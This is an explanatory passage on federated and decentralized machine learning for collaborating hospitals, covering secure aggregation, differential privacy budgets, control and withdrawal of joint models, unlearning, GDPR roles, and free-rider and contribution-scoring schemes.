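Secure aggregation is hard to combine with uploading only some parameters. If each of the three hospitals independently picks a random 10% of the parameters to upload, about 90% of the updated parameters come from only one hospital, so the "sum" for each is that hospital's own value. *Sparsified Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2021), which proposes a protocol for such partial updates, therefore measures privacy by how many honest parties contribute to each sum.

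### What the sum still reveals

Hospital A can still subtract its own 3 from 12, which leaves 9 for B and C combined. If A and B cooperate, they can also subtract B's 5, which leaves C's update of 4. In a group of three, secure aggregation therefore protects against a curious server but not against two members who cooperate.

The server can also estimate a participant's update by comparing rounds. If C misses the next round and the other updates hardly change, the sum falls from 12 to about 8, and the server can attribute the difference of about 4 to C. *SoK* notes that an attacker can also try to reconstruct training data from aggregated gradients. Secure aggregation also does not stop the finished model from revealing who was in the training data.

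### Differential privacy

Differential privacy compares what could happen with and without one record. A randomized procedure M, such as training with noise, is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

for every two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and every set S of possible results. A smaller ε means stronger protection. *How to deploy machine learning with differential privacy?* gives the intuition with a patient called Jane Smith: if her record hardly affects the result, the model cannot have memorized it.

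Suppose an attacker initially thinks there is a 50% chance that Jane's record is in the data. If δ is zero, ε limits how certain the attacker can become:

| ε | Largest ratio of probabilities, e^ε | Highest possible certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 3 | 20 | 95% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% |

These limits hold even if the attacker knows every other record, so a real attacker will often learn much less. A large ε makes the guarantee weak, but it does not mean that the data are exposed.

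The small extra probability δ allows for rare failures. It should be far below 1/N for N records, because a program that published one randomly chosen record in full would satisfy the definition with δ = 1/N.

The strength of the guarantee also depends on what counts as one record. If a patient has five scans in the data, a guarantee of ε = 1 per scan weakens to ε = 5 for the patient, and δ grows too. Only 27% of the 22 systems that *SoK* reviewed protect everything a person contributes. Doing so is relatively simple on phones because each party is usually one person. Protecting a whole hospital would be much harder, because the noise would have to hide up to half of the 1,000 scans.

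### Clipping and noise

Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, developed the standard way to train neural networks with this guarantee. Each step of training goes as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of about L records and compute a separate gradient for each.
2. Shorten any gradient longer than a limit C to length C. With C = 1, the gradient (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8).
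3. Add up the gradients and add normally distributed noise with standard deviation σC to every value.
4. Divide by L and take a step in the opposite direction.

Clipping limits each record's gradient to a maximum length C, so the noise only has to hide a contribution of that size. If C is too small, the average clipped gradient may point in the wrong direction, and if C is too large, more noise has to be added. Abadi and colleagues suggest setting C to the median length of the unclipped gradients.

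The added computing time depends on where the clipping takes place. In *SoK*'s test with 100 parties on a fast local network, a federated training step took 0.19 seconds without differential privacy and 0.25 seconds with it. Most of the increase came from computing a separate gradient for every record. When two servers trained on secret-shared data instead, differential privacy increased the time for one batch from 6.5 seconds to more than 20 minutes.

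### Adding up the budget

Each training step reveals a little more about the data, so ε is often called a privacy budget that training uses up. Under simple composition, the ε values add up, so 100 steps with ε = 0.1 each give a total of 10. This bound is valid but pessimistic because it assumes the worst outcome at every step.

The moments accountant of Abadi and colleagues gives a tighter bound on the total privacy loss by tracking the distribution of the loss and using the fact that most random samples do not include a given record. The bound grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps. With σ = 4, δ = 10⁻⁵ and 1% of the data per step, it gives ε = 1.26 after 100 epochs and 2.55 after 400. For the same training and noise, the best earlier analysis gave 9.34 and 24.22.

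Researchers now often use related definitions that are easier to add up, such as Rényi differential privacy and zero-concentrated differential privacy (zCDP). zCDP has a single parameter, ρ, which adds up over the rounds and gives

ε = ρ + 2√(ρ · ln(1/δ))

The same guarantee therefore looks stricter when stated as ρ than as ε. For example, ρ = 0.5 corresponds to an ε of about 5.3 at δ = 10⁻⁵.

### The noisy selective SGD of 2015

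The noisy version of Shokri and Shmatikov's selective SGD gave little protection because its privacy budget covered only one parameter at a time. Each party divides its budget for an epoch equally among the values it may upload. It picks a parameter at random, adds noise to both the size of that parameter's change and a threshold, and compares the two. If the change passes the threshold, the party adds fresh noise to the change, clips the result to between −0.001 and 0.001, and uploads it.

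The 2015 graphs plot accuracy against the budget per parameter, from 0.001 to 100. A budget of 1 looks strict on this scale. But a party that uploads 10% of the simple digit network's parameters sends 14,010 values, so the total under simple composition is

14,010 × 1 = 14,010 per epoch

The corresponding limit on the ratio of probabilities, e^14,010, has 6,085 digits, so it guarantees practically no privacy. The experiments with noise used a smaller convolutional network, for which the total ε would be 10,550. Converting the 14,010 separate guarantees to zCDP gives a tighter total, but ε is still about 7,600 per epoch at δ = 10⁻⁵. Abadi and colleagues put the total privacy loss per party on the digits at more than several thousand.

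The individual values are very noisy. At a budget of 1 per parameter, the 2015 formula gives noise with an average size of 0.018, which is 18 times the largest value a party may upload. A change of 0.001 keeps its correct sign only about 53% of the time. Thousands of these values together may still reveal a lot, even though one alone reveals almost nothing.

A total privacy budget of 1 per epoch would have left 0.00007 for each of the 14,010 values, far below the lowest budget in the graphs. Shokri and Shmatikov found that their noisy scheme beat training alone when many parties shared a large fraction of their values, but sharing a large fraction also makes the total budget grow fastest.

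### Where to add the noise

Suppose noise with standard deviation σ is enough to protect the sum of n updates. A trusted server can add it once. If the parties do not trust the server, each can add noise of size σ before uploading, which is called local differential privacy. Independent noise partly cancels, so the sum then has noise of size σ√n, which is √n times as much as with a trusted server.

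| Method | Noise in the sum | Noise in the average | Average with 100 parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trusted server adds σ | σ | σ/n | 0.01σ |
| Each party adds σ | σ√n | σ/√n | 0.1σ |
| Each party adds σ/√n and uses secure aggregation | σ | σ/n | 0.01σ |

The last method gives the accuracy of the first without a trusted server. With 100 parties, each adds noise of only 0.1σ, which would be too little to protect its update if the server received it directly. Secure aggregation hides the individual updates, so the server receives only their sum, with the full noise σ. *SoK* gives the example of a Google system for collecting usage statistics, in which local noise hid a signal common to a million users, despite billions of reports.

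The small amounts of noise are enough only if the parties keep them secret. If t parties collude, they can subtract their own noise from the sum. To allow for this, each party has to add noise with variance σ²/(n − t) instead of σ²/n. With 100 parties and 50 colluders, the total noise rises to 1.41σ. In a group of three hospitals where any two might collude, each hospital has to add the full σ, so secure aggregation no longer reduces the noise. Dropouts also remove noise from the sum, and the parties can allow for them in the same way.

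Servers can also generate the noise jointly using secure computation, so that nobody knows it or can subtract it. This avoids the extra noise otherwise needed to protect against collusion, but in *SoK*'s test it increased the time for a federated training step from 0.25 to 3.11 seconds.

### Accuracy in recent tests

*SoK* compared these options on handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing, with a network of about 90,000 parameters. In the federated tests, 100 of 1,000 simulated parties took part in each round. The table shows accuracy in percent at δ = 10⁻⁵.

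| Method | Digits, ε = 1 | ε = 3 | ε = 8 | Clothing, ε = 1 | ε = 3 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled data, noise added once | 95.8 | 96.3 | 96.4 | 82.8 | 83.8 | 83.9 |
| Federated, noise added once | 87.1 | 89.7 | 90.0 | 78.0 | 81.6 | 82.7 |
| Federated, small local noise, 50 may collude | 80.0 | 87.1 | 87.7 | 69.5 | 79.9 | 82.3 |
| Federated, small local noise, 99 may collude | 15.2 | 47.5 | 72.7 | 13.1 | 31.4 | 59.2 |
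| Federated, full local noise | 39.6 | 63.0 | 69.6 | 16.7 | 57.5 | 63.7 |

Without noise, pooled training reached 96.6% accuracy on digits and 86.0% on clothing, while federated training reached 92.3% and 85.4%. With noise added once, federated accuracy fell by 2.3 points on digits and 2.7 on clothing at ε = 8, and by 5.2 and 7.4 points at ε = 1. Rounding the updates for encryption probably caused part of these losses. Assumptions about collusion sometimes affected accuracy more than ε did. At ε = 3, allowing for 99 colluders instead of 50 reduced accuracy on digits from 87.1% to 47.5%.

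Harder tasks can lose more accuracy. In experiments that Abadi and colleagues ran on pooled data in 2016, accuracy on digits fell from 98.3% without noise to 97% at ε = 8 and 95% at ε = 2. On small colour photos, it fell from about 80% to 73% and 67% at the same values of ε, even though the network had already learned its convolutional layers from public images. The results on digits and clothing may therefore underestimate the loss on medical scans.

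### Private training on phones

Daly and colleagues compared two systems that Gboard has used. The current one trains inside secure hardware. In the earlier one, phones computed updates and the server combined them with secure aggregation and differential privacy.

Both systems use algorithms in which the noise of one round partly cancels that of earlier rounds. These algorithms need less noise if each phone takes part rarely and at long intervals. In the earlier system, the schedule depended on when phones were available. In 5,000 rounds of training an English model, one phone could take part up to eight times, as few as 561 rounds apart. The new system collects the data first and can plan the schedule, so each phone took part at most three times, at least 1,822 rounds apart. For the same guarantee of ρ = 0.232, the new system needed a noise level of 5.16, and the earlier one would have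 needed 9.54.

Google then tested a new model against the existing one, with 3.5 million devices in each group. The new model had a privacy budget about a third as large (ρ = 0.215 instead of 0.641) and trained in three weeks instead of two months, but typing speed and the share of words that users corrected stayed about the same. At δ = 10⁻¹⁰, a reasonable choice for millions of phones, the budgets correspond to ε of about 4.7 for the new model and 8.3 for the existing one.

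The test shows that a better schedule can strengthen the guarantee without making the keyboard noticeably worse. It does not measure how much accuracy is lost compared with training without noise, because the existing model also used differential privacy. The new system has so far trained only models with up to 10 million parameters, which is tiny compared with current language models.

### Protection between peers

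In gossip training, a party's neighbours see its model directly, so the simplest protection is for each party to add all the necessary noise itself. In an early scheme by Cheng and colleagues, each party clips its gradient and adds noise before exchanging models. But *Optimizing Privacy-Utility Trade-off in Decentralized Learning with Generalized Correlated Noise* (2025) notes that this noise accumulates as the models mix, which slows training and reduces accuracy.

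Noise that cancels can help here too. In a method called DECOR, each pair of neighbours agrees on a random value that one adds and the other subtracts, much like a mask. Each party also adds a smaller amount of independent noise. The shared noise hides individual models but cancels in the mixing step. The independent noise remains and limits what the average reveals. The 2025 paper extends this idea beyond pairs of neighbours and adapts the noise to the network's connections and averaging weights.

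*Unified Privacy Guarantees for Decentralized Learning via Matrix Factorization* (2025) takes the mathematics behind noise that cancels across rounds, which Gboard also uses, and applies it to training between peers. It proves tighter privacy guarantees than earlier analyses and introduces an algorithm, MAFALDA-SGD, that outperforms existing ones. This field is young, and in late 2024 Allaart and colleagues left serverless training out of the main part of their survey because its protections were still emerging.

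Three hospitals that are all connected have a simpler option. Each can send its masked update to the other two, and all three can add up the masked values to learn the same sum a server would compute. Each hospital can also add its share of the noise before masking.

### Who loses the most accuracy?

Small datasets need more noise for the same guarantee. Abadi and colleagues proved that a sufficient noise level σ is proportional to

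(L/N) · √(T · ln(1/δ)) / ε

where L is the number of records per step, N is the total number and T is the number of steps. The noise in the average gradient is σC/L, so L cancels and the noise is proportional to 1/N. With the same ε, δ, C and number of steps, hospital A would need five times as much noise with its own 200 scans as the three hospitals would with all 1,000. Compared with a dataset of 60,000 digits, it would need 300 times as much. A small hospital that requires differential privacy therefore has an additional reason to join a larger group.

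Clipping and noise make rare cases harder to learn, even in a large dataset. Suppose that 10 of the 1,000 scans show a rare tumour and 500 show a common one. After clipping, the rare scans can contribute at most 0.01C to the average gradient, while the common ones can contribute up to 0.5C. If the noise in a given direction has a standard deviation of 0.01C, it is as large as the strongest possible signal from the rare tumour but only a fiftieth of that from the common one. Clipping may weaken the rare signal further, because scans that the network still gets wrong tend to have the largest gradients, which clipping shrinks the most.

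Part of this loss is unavoidable. A model that must stay nearly the same when any one record is removed cannot learn to recognize a disease from a single patient. A party with unusual data may be at a similar disadvantage if few other parties have such cases. *SoK* notes that private federated training falls further behind private pooled training when the parties' data differ, for example when each party has examples of only one class.

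Average accuracy can hide these losses. If a tumour appears in 1% of scans and the network's accuracy on it falls from 80% to 20%, overall accuracy drops by only 0.6 percentage points. The digit and clothing datasets have about the same number of examples in each class, so results on them are weak evidence of how well a network will detect rare diseases. Before adopting a private model, hospitals should compare it with one trained without noise, separately for each diagnosis and each hospital.

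## Who sets the goal, keeps the model and can withdraw?

A hospital that keeps its scans on its own computers still may not control what others do with the joint model. Control over a collaboration consists of five powers, which the frameworks distribute as follows:

| Power | Standalone | Centralized | Distributed | Decentralized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing what the model learns | The party | The operator | Usually the server's operator, sometimes the parties by agreement | The parties by agreement |
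| Inspecting the training | The party | The operator, including all the data | The operator sees updates or their sum; each party sees its own data and the joint model | Each party sees its own data and its neighbours' models |
| Holding the finished model | The party | The operator | The operator and usually the parties | Each party has its own copy |
| Stopping the process | The party | The operator | The operator; a party can only stop taking part | Nobody alone; a party can only stop taking part |
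| Taking data out | The party deletes its data and retrains | The operator has to delete and retrain | The party can delete its files, but the others have to retrain | As in distributed training, and every party has to replace its copy |

### Control without seeing the data

Shokri and Shmatikov object that when data is pooled for training, its owners have no say in the model's goal and may not even know what it is. In their own system, the parties agree on the goal beforehand, but training through a server can work just as well without such an agreement. For example, Google decides what its keyboard models should predict, and phone owners have no say in it.

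A server operator who never sees a scan can still choose the labels, the starting parameters, the hospitals that take part in each round and the weight each one gets. The operator decides when to stop training and which version to release. For example, the operator could fit the model to patients at hospitals A and C by leaving hospital B out of most rounds.

In distributed training, the hospitals have one check that pooling lacks, because they run the training program themselves and can read it first. An operator with pooled scans could secretly train a second network to predict something else, such as the patients' ages. Without the scans, the operator would have to send the hospitals a program for this, try to infer the ages from their updates, or adapt the finished model to the new task.

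*TechDispatch on Federated Learning* (AEPD and EDPS, 2025), by the privacy regulators for Spain and the EU's institutions, says that keeping data local could help prevent unlawful reuse. This is true of the raw data, but anyone with a copy of the model can still adapt it.

In a peer network, the parties have to agree on technical changes too, because they can average only models with matching layers. Adding a new diagnosis to the output layer, for example, requires all three hospitals to switch to the new model in the same round. If C refuses, A and B must either give up the change or continue without C.

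Inspection is harder in both collaborative frameworks, because nobody sees all the records. The AEPD and EDPS describe several partial substitutes:

- The server can ask for statistics about each party's data.
- Private set intersection, a cryptographic method, can find the records that two datasets have in common without exchanging the datasets.
- The server can add one party's update to the joint model and test whether its predictions improve.
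- The server can measure how far a party's parameters move during training. Some researchers take a large change as a sign of good data, but others have found that the opposite may hold for non-IID data.

Testing single updates conflicts with secure aggregation and could penalize a hospital whose rare cases do not appear in the test data.

In distributed training, each party usually holds the model because it needs the current parameters to compute the next update. A hospital can then use its copy on new patients without sharing their scans, whereas an operator that trains on pooled data may keep the model and require hospitals to send it every new case. An agreement can forbid a party to use its copy for other purposes, but such agreements are hard to enforce. Split learning keeps either side from having a full copy by giving each only some of the layers, and some internet-scale training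 runs also spread the parameters so that no participant has them all.

An operator can end distributed training by switching off the server, although this does not delete the copies of the model that parties already have. A peer network has no central server to switch off. If hospital A discovers that the joint model misses a certain kind of tumour, it can leave and warn the others, but B and C can carry on. The hospitals could agree in advance that any member may call a halt, but this would work only if each of them complied.

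### Why deletion is not enough

If hospital C deletes its scans and leaves, the joint model still contains parameters that C helped to set. Subtracting the sum of C's updates from the model would not remove C's influence, because the other hospitals' updates also depended on C's.

Suppose the hospitals have equal weights and train a single parameter, starting from 0. A and B each have the lowest loss at 0, and C at 9. With a learning rate of 0.5 and one step per round, the joint parameter moves to 1.5 and then to 2.25. Over these two rounds, C contributes +2.75, and A and B together contribute −0.5 because their updates pull the parameter back toward 0. Subtracting C's contribution leaves −0.5, although A and B would have stayed at 0 without C. After ten rounds, the parameter is about 3, and subtraction gives about −8.

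The reliable solution is to retrain without C. If C took part from the start, A and B have to repeat the whole training. Without C's half of the 1,000 scans, each epoch takes about half the computation, but both hospitals have to be available again for every round. If C joined in round 81 of 100 and somebody saved the model from round 80, they repeat only the last 20 rounds. The new model may also be worse, especially if C was the only cancer centre.

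Retraining is impractical when parties leave all the time. Google's newer keyboard model took three weeks to train, so it could not start again whenever a phone owner withdrew. Federated unlearning tries to remove a party's influence with less work. There are two common approaches:

- The server stores every party's past updates. When C leaves, the server discards C's updates and replays the others', with some extra training at A and B to correct them. This saves computation but needs a lot of storage. For a network with 7 billion parameters of 32 bits each, one update takes 28 gigabytes, so 100 rounds with three hospitals would take 8.4 terabytes.
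- C trains the model in the wrong direction, raising its loss on C's scans, and A and B then repair the damage with a few ordinary rounds. This needs no stored updates, but C has to cooperate before it deletes its scans. It can also damage what the model learned from similar scans at A and B.

Storing individual updates also conflicts with secure aggregation, which is meant to hide them. Parties may therefore have to choose between hiding their updates and being able to remove their influence from the model later with little computation.

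Approximate unlearning is also hard to verify. The best check is to compare the result with a model retrained without C, but avoiding that retraining is the reason to use approximate unlearning. The remaining hospitals can run membership attacks to test whether C's scans still have a detectable effect on the model, but a failed attack does not prove that the scans have no remaining influence.

Differential privacy can make unlearning less necessary. If the guarantee covers everything a party contributed and ε is small, the model is already close to what it would have been without that party. Such a guarantee is realistic for phones but not for large hospitals. A hospital could still use a guarantee that covers single records, which could help when one patient withdraws.

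Withdrawal is hardest in a peer network, because every party has a copy of the model and would have to retrain or replace it. A blockchain makes withdrawal harder still, because nobody can alter its entries. Lyu and colleagues designed a system in which the parties exchange gradients through these entries, and they present this as a way to keep an audit trail. C could leave, but its old gradients would remain on the chain.

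### FlexOlmo: modules that can be left out

Withdrawal would be easy if each party's data affected only its own part of the model. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025), from the Allen Institute for AI and several universities, presents a language model built this way. The model is a mixture of experts, meaning that some layers contain several modules and a router chooses which of them process each word or word fragment.

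The owners never exchange updates during training. They build the model as follows:

1. Every owner starts from the same public model, which has 7 billion parameters.
2. The owner copies the feedforward blocks, the parts of each layer that process each word separately, to create a module. It trains this module on its own data alongside the original blocks, which stay frozen along with everything else in the public model.
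3. The owner also trains a router entry, a list of numbers that indicates which inputs suit the module.
4. A coordinator puts all the modules and router entries into one model, with no further training.

Each module learns to work with the same frozen public model, so modules that their owners trained separately also work with one another. Without this step, the average score in a test with four datasets fell from 46.7 to 38.8, not far above the public model's 36.9.

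In a layer with several modules, the output is

y = Σᵢ pᵢ · Mᵢ(x)

where x is the input, Mᵢ(x) is the output of module i, and the weight pᵢ depends on how well x matches that module's router entry. Suppose the router uses the public module and those of hospitals A and B, with weights of 21%, 58% and 21%. If A withdraws, the coordinator deletes A's module and router entry, and the other two get 50% each for the same input. Neither needs retraining, because neither ever depended on A's data.

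Shi and colleagues compared FlexOlmo with models trained jointly on all the data. These are the average scores with the public dataset and three others, covering mathematics, code and educational text:

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Public model alone | 36.9 |
| Best earlier method of merging separate models | 43.4 |
| FlexOlmo | 47.8 |
| Joint training, same computation but half the data | 46.3 |
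| Joint training, all the data but twice the computation | 51.5 |

The model built from separate modules therefore scored 3.7 points lower than the one trained jointly on all the data, though part of that gap may come from the extra computation. In the full test with seven additional datasets, FlexOlmo scored 52.4 and the public model 42.4. Shi and colleagues report an average improvement of 41% over the public model, but FlexOlmo's average score was only 30% higher in the smaller test and 24% higher in the full one.

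Removing the news module made the model worse at writing news but hardly changed its performance on unrelated tasks. An owner who withdraws would want this result, but the test was limited. The researchers trained all the modules themselves, and most of the "closed" datasets were public texts used in place of confidential ones.

The guarantee is also weaker if the coordinator uses an optional final step, in which each owner picks public texts that resemble its own data and the coordinator tunes all the router entries together on those texts. If an owner later leaves, the remaining entries keep a slight trace of that owner unless the coordinator repeats the tuning. Skipping the step avoids this problem, and it lowered the score in the full test by only 1.1 points.

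Removing a module does not remove copies that others have downloaded. It also removes a whole dataset at once, so if one patient withdraws, the hospital has to retrain its module or use unlearning, though the rest of the model can stay the same. The modular design also makes the model larger. The full version has 37 billion parameters, of which it uses 20 billion at a time.

Sharing a module can still expose data. Shi and colleagues gave models the first 32 tokens (words or word fragments) of each of 10,000 mathematical documents and tried to make them complete the document. They recovered 0.7% of the documents from FlexOlmo, 1.6% from a separate model trained on the same mathematical texts, and 0.1% from a public model not trained on them. They recommend that owners of sensitive data train their modules with differential privacy.

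### Who is legally responsible?

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the main responsibility lies with the controller, the person or organization that decides why and how to process personal data. A processor handles the data on a controller's behalf and has fewer duties. Organizations that make these decisions together are joint controllers. They must agree on who is responsible for what, but a patient can exercise their rights against any of them.

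A hospital that trains alone is the controller. For joint training, *Determining the legal qualification of AI system providers*, guidance from the French privacy regulator CNIL, gives an example similar to the case of the three hospitals. Hospitals that choose the same federated learning protocol to develop a medical imaging system are joint controllers because they decide on the goal and the method together. The same reasoning should apply to a peer network, where the hospitals would still be responsible without a central server.

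The server operator's role depends on what it decides. If it only runs the software on the hospitals' instructions, it is probably a processor. If it helps choose the goal and the data, it may be a joint controller even though it never sees a scan. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, supports this view in a footnote to its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (July 2026). The footnote cites a case about a Facebook page in which the EU's highest court held that a joint controller need not have access to the data.

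### Are updates and models personal data?

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous information, so whether it applies to an update or a model depends largely on whether that update or model can reveal something about an identifiable person. The AEPD and EDPS warn against assuming that either is anonymous. They think reconstructing data from updates is difficult, and perhaps impossible in most cases, but they want controllers to assess the risk in each system before training begins.

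Whether data count as personal can also depend on which organization holds them. In September 2025, the EU's highest court held in *EDPS v SRB* that data with names replaced by codes are not automatically personal data for everyone who receives them (Joshi, Brookes and Young, 2026, *The EDPB's draft anonymization guidelines*). A research institute that receives such data and uses them for its own purposes may therefore be able to treat them as anonymous.

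A server operator that works for the hospitals cannot rely on this. According to the EDPB draft, a processor must judge the data from the controller's perspective, so updates that are personal data for the hospitals are also personal data for the operator. The court also held that a controller must tell people which recipients will get their data, even if those recipients cannot identify them.

The draft tests whether someone can isolate one person's record, link it to other data, or infer something about that person. Data are anonymous if none of these is possible, and need further analysis if any of them is. An update from which the server can reconstruct a patient's scan would be hard to defend as anonymous. A sum of updates from many hospitals, with enough noise added, has a much better chance of passing.

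For finished models, the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) requires that the likelihood of obtaining training data about a person be insignificant, both by direct extraction from the model and through queries. Regulators decide case by case and may demand stronger evidence for a public model than for one that only employees can use. Differential privacy and tests against known attacks count in a model's favour, but the EDPB notes that passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks it covers.

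If one hospital had no legal right to use its patients' data, a regulator can order the controllers to erase the unlawful part of the dataset. Where that is not possible, it can order them to erase the whole dataset or the model, if this is proportionate. The regulator may consider whether retraining would solve the problem, so hospitals that save earlier versions of the model may lose less.

If the finished model is anonymous, the EDPB considers that the GDPR does not apply to its later use and that unlawful training should not affect that use. If the model is not anonymous, the EDPB expects a hospital that receives it from others to check whether they trained it lawfully.

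### Ownership by contract

Data-protection law does not settle who owns the model. It is also unclear whether copyright protects its trained parameters. Trade-secret law protects them only while their holders take reasonable steps to keep them secret. Collaborations therefore rely heavily on contracts, which they rarely publish in full.

A system's design can determine who keeps the model. In MELLODDY, ten drug companies shared the lower layers of their networks, but each kept private the output layers that made predictions for its own laboratory tests, so every company had a complete model that the others could not reproduce. In Eli Lilly's TuneLab, one company supplies the models. This is simpler to administer but makes the partners more dependent on the supplier.

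For the three hospitals, a contract should answer at least these questions:

- Can a hospital that leaves keep using the joint model and the version it tuned on its own patients?
- Who may sell or publish the model, and how do the hospitals divide the income?
- How many hospitals must agree to change the goal, admit a member or stop the training?
- If a hospital or patient withdraws, who pays for retraining, and by when must everyone delete the old copies?

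The hospitals should decide who can withdraw before they choose a training method. They can easily keep a promise to remove one hospital's influence within a month if they use separate modules, but may be unable to keep it with a jointly trained model if nobody saved its earlier versions.

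## What happens when parties contribute little or sabotage training?

In ordinary distributed training, every party receives the same joint model, even free riders that contribute nothing useful. Saboteurs do more harm by sending updates that make the model worse. A group can score contributions or combine updates with a more robust rule than a plain average, but both remedies may penalize honest parties with unusual data.

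### Free riding

In an example from Lyu and colleagues, party A has a model with 90% accuracy, B has one with 80%, and C has neither a model nor data. C uploads made-up gradients that do not disturb the training and ends up with the same model as A and B. This prospect can keep good contributors away. A large bank, for instance, may not want to train on its best data if smaller competitors get the resulting model.

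*Incentive-Based Federated Learning* (2025) describes several ways a free rider can disguise itself. It can return the joint model unchanged, add a little noise to it, or send the difference between two earlier joint models, which resembles a real update because it is derived from real updates. *Dynamic Free-Rider Detection in Cross-Silo Federated Learning via Simulated Attack Patterns* (2026) also considers parties that start honestly and stop contributing later, which a check in the first rounds would miss.

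Training usually still converges, but free riders can slow it down. Federated averaging relies on each party to report how many examples it has. If hospital C had invented its 500 scans and returned the model unchanged, it would have half the weight, and the joint model would move only half as far each round as it would with A and B alone.

Detecting a free rider takes time. *Data-Free Contribution Estimation in Federated Learning using Gradient von Neumann Entropy* (2026) tested a way to score contributions without test data, using groups of five that included one free rider. The score identified the free rider with high accuracy only in the middle and later phases of training, after the free rider had already received many versions of the model.

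### Paying for contributions

A group could instead pay its members according to how much each one improves the model. The standard measure is the Shapley value, which averages a party's improvement over all the orders in which the parties could join:

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of parties, v(S) is the value of the model that group S would train, and the sum runs over all groups that do not include party i.

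Suppose guessing gives 50% accuracy, A alone reaches 90%, B alone 80%, and the two together 94%. C adds nothing to any group. If A joins before B, A adds 40 points and B adds 4. If B joins first, B adds 30 and A adds 14. Averaging over the two orders gives Shapley values of 27 for A and 17 for B. C gets 0, and the three values add up to the whole improvement of 44 points.

Leave-one-out, a measure that takes less computation, credits each party with what the group would lose without it. A gets 14 points and B gets 4, which leaves most of the improvement uncredited. Two hospitals with identical scans would both score zero, because the group would lose nothing if either one left.

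The exact Shapley value requires a model for every possible group of parties. Ten parties can form 2¹⁰ = 1,024 groups. *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* (2026) gives the number as 10!, or 3,628,800, but that is the number of orders in which the parties can join. With 20 parties there are more than a million groups, and *Rewarding the Heroes* (2026) notes that even methods that sample the orders need thousands of computationally heavy evaluations. Three hospitals need only seven models, so they could do the exact calculation.

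They would also have to agree on a test set that includes rare diseases, or a hospital that contributes such cases would get no credit for them.

Secure aggregation creates another obstacle, because the server sees only the sum of the updates and cannot build models for smaller groups. But each party knows its own update, so it can test the joint model without that update and the starting model with only that update. The Fair-Private score, from *Beyond Leave-One-Out* (Jaramillo Velez, Biczok and colleagues, 2026), averages the differences the update makes in these two tests, then rescales the parties' averages to add up to the value of the joint model. In the example above, the scores equal the Shapley values.

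However, each party reports its own score and can exaggerate it. A second score, Everybody-Else, uses the other parties' measurements instead. This prevents a party from raising its own score directly, but it gives the free rider C 11 points, compared with 17.75 for A and 15.25 for B. A party can still lower the others' scores by reporting false measurements.

With nine parties and four image datasets, both scores ranked the parties much as the true Shapley value did. Their rank correlations with it were 0.83 to 0.98, compared with 0.48 to 0.75 for leave-one-out. These results support using the scores to rank honest contributors, but Everybody-Else is unsuitable for a group that wants to pay free riders nothing.

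### Better models for better contributors

Lyu and colleagues' 2019 scheme, FPPDL, rewards parties with accuracy instead of money. It works as follows:

1. Each party trains a model alone. It also trains a generator, with differential privacy, that produces artificial images resembling its data, and publishes some of these without labels.
2. The other parties label the images with their own models. The publisher adds its own labels and takes the majority label for each image. Each other party's credibility is the share of images on which it agreed with the majority, rescaled so that the scores add up to 1.
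3. Each party receives points in proportion to its sharing level, the fraction of its gradients that it is willing to release. With four parties, a network of 140,106 parameters and a sharing level of 10%, this is about 42,000 points.
4. In every round, a party buys gradients from the others at one point each and asks for more from those with higher credibility. The seller earns the points and sends its largest gradients, up to its sharing level. The buyer can decrypt only the sum of everything it receives.
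5. The buyer adds this sum to its own update. Parties buy different gradients, so they end up with different models.
6. The parties repeat the labelling test with their current models. The new result counts for 80% of the credibility score and the old score for 20%. If most parties report that someone has fallen below a threshold, the blockchain removes that party.

The threshold is two thirds of the average score. With four parties, each one rates three others with scores that sum to 1, so the average is 0.33 and the threshold is 0.22. Suppose the three agree with the majority on 90, 85 and 10 of 100 images. Their scores are 0.49, 0.46 and 0.05, so the third party falls below the threshold. A free rider that guesses randomly among ten digits would also match the majority on about 10 images. When Lyu and colleagues set the threshold at the average itself, training ended within five rounds,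 presumably because some party is almost always below average.

They measure fairness by the correlation between each party's contribution and the accuracy of its final model. When the parties have different amounts of data, the contribution is the accuracy that a party reaches alone. These are the results for handwritten digits with a convolutional network, averaged over five trials:

| Parties | Distributed training | FPPDL |
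|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.97 | 0.98 |
| 15 | 0.03 | 0.90 |
| 30 | 0.13 | 0.75 |
| 50 | 0.14 | 0.72 |

With four parties, each correlation is based on only four points, so it is very noisy. If two normally distributed quantities are unrelated, their correlation across four points is equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1. Averaging five trials helps less if they all use the same four parties. Distributed training had a correlation of 0.05 with the simple network in the same setting, so the −0.97 is poor evidence that distributed training harms large contributors. The comparison with 50 parties is more reliable, and FPPDL's correlation was at least 0.60 in every test, including those on house numbers.

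The correlation also ignores how large the differences in accuracy are. Final accuracies of 96.21%, 96.22%, 96.23% and 96.24% could give a correlation close to 1 or −1, although the models are practically equally good. Parties that never collaborated would have a correlation of exactly 1, because their final accuracy would be the accuracy they reached alone. FPPDL has each party train alone for the first ten epochs to increase fairness. A high correlation is worth having only if the parties also gain accuracy, as they did in these tests.

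All the tests used IID data, where a model that disagrees with the majority is usually weak. Among real hospitals, a model may disagree because it was trained on different patients. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge in their 2020 paper that an honest party with unusual data may get a low score, and consider it reasonable to isolate that party because the others would gain little from it. This would be a bad rule for a group of hospitals whose only cancer centre sees cases the others rarely see.

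FPPDL also relies on a trusted dealer to hand out the secret keys, even though Lyu and colleagues assume that parties trust no third party. They mention that the parties could instead generate the keys jointly with a cryptographic protocol, which would remove the dealer but add work.

A more serious weakness is that the credibility test checks the parties' labels, not the gradients they trade. Lyu and colleagues concede that a saboteur could label the artificial images correctly and then send harmful gradients. They argue that such a party would probably not get a good model itself, but this may not deter a saboteur who doesn't want one.

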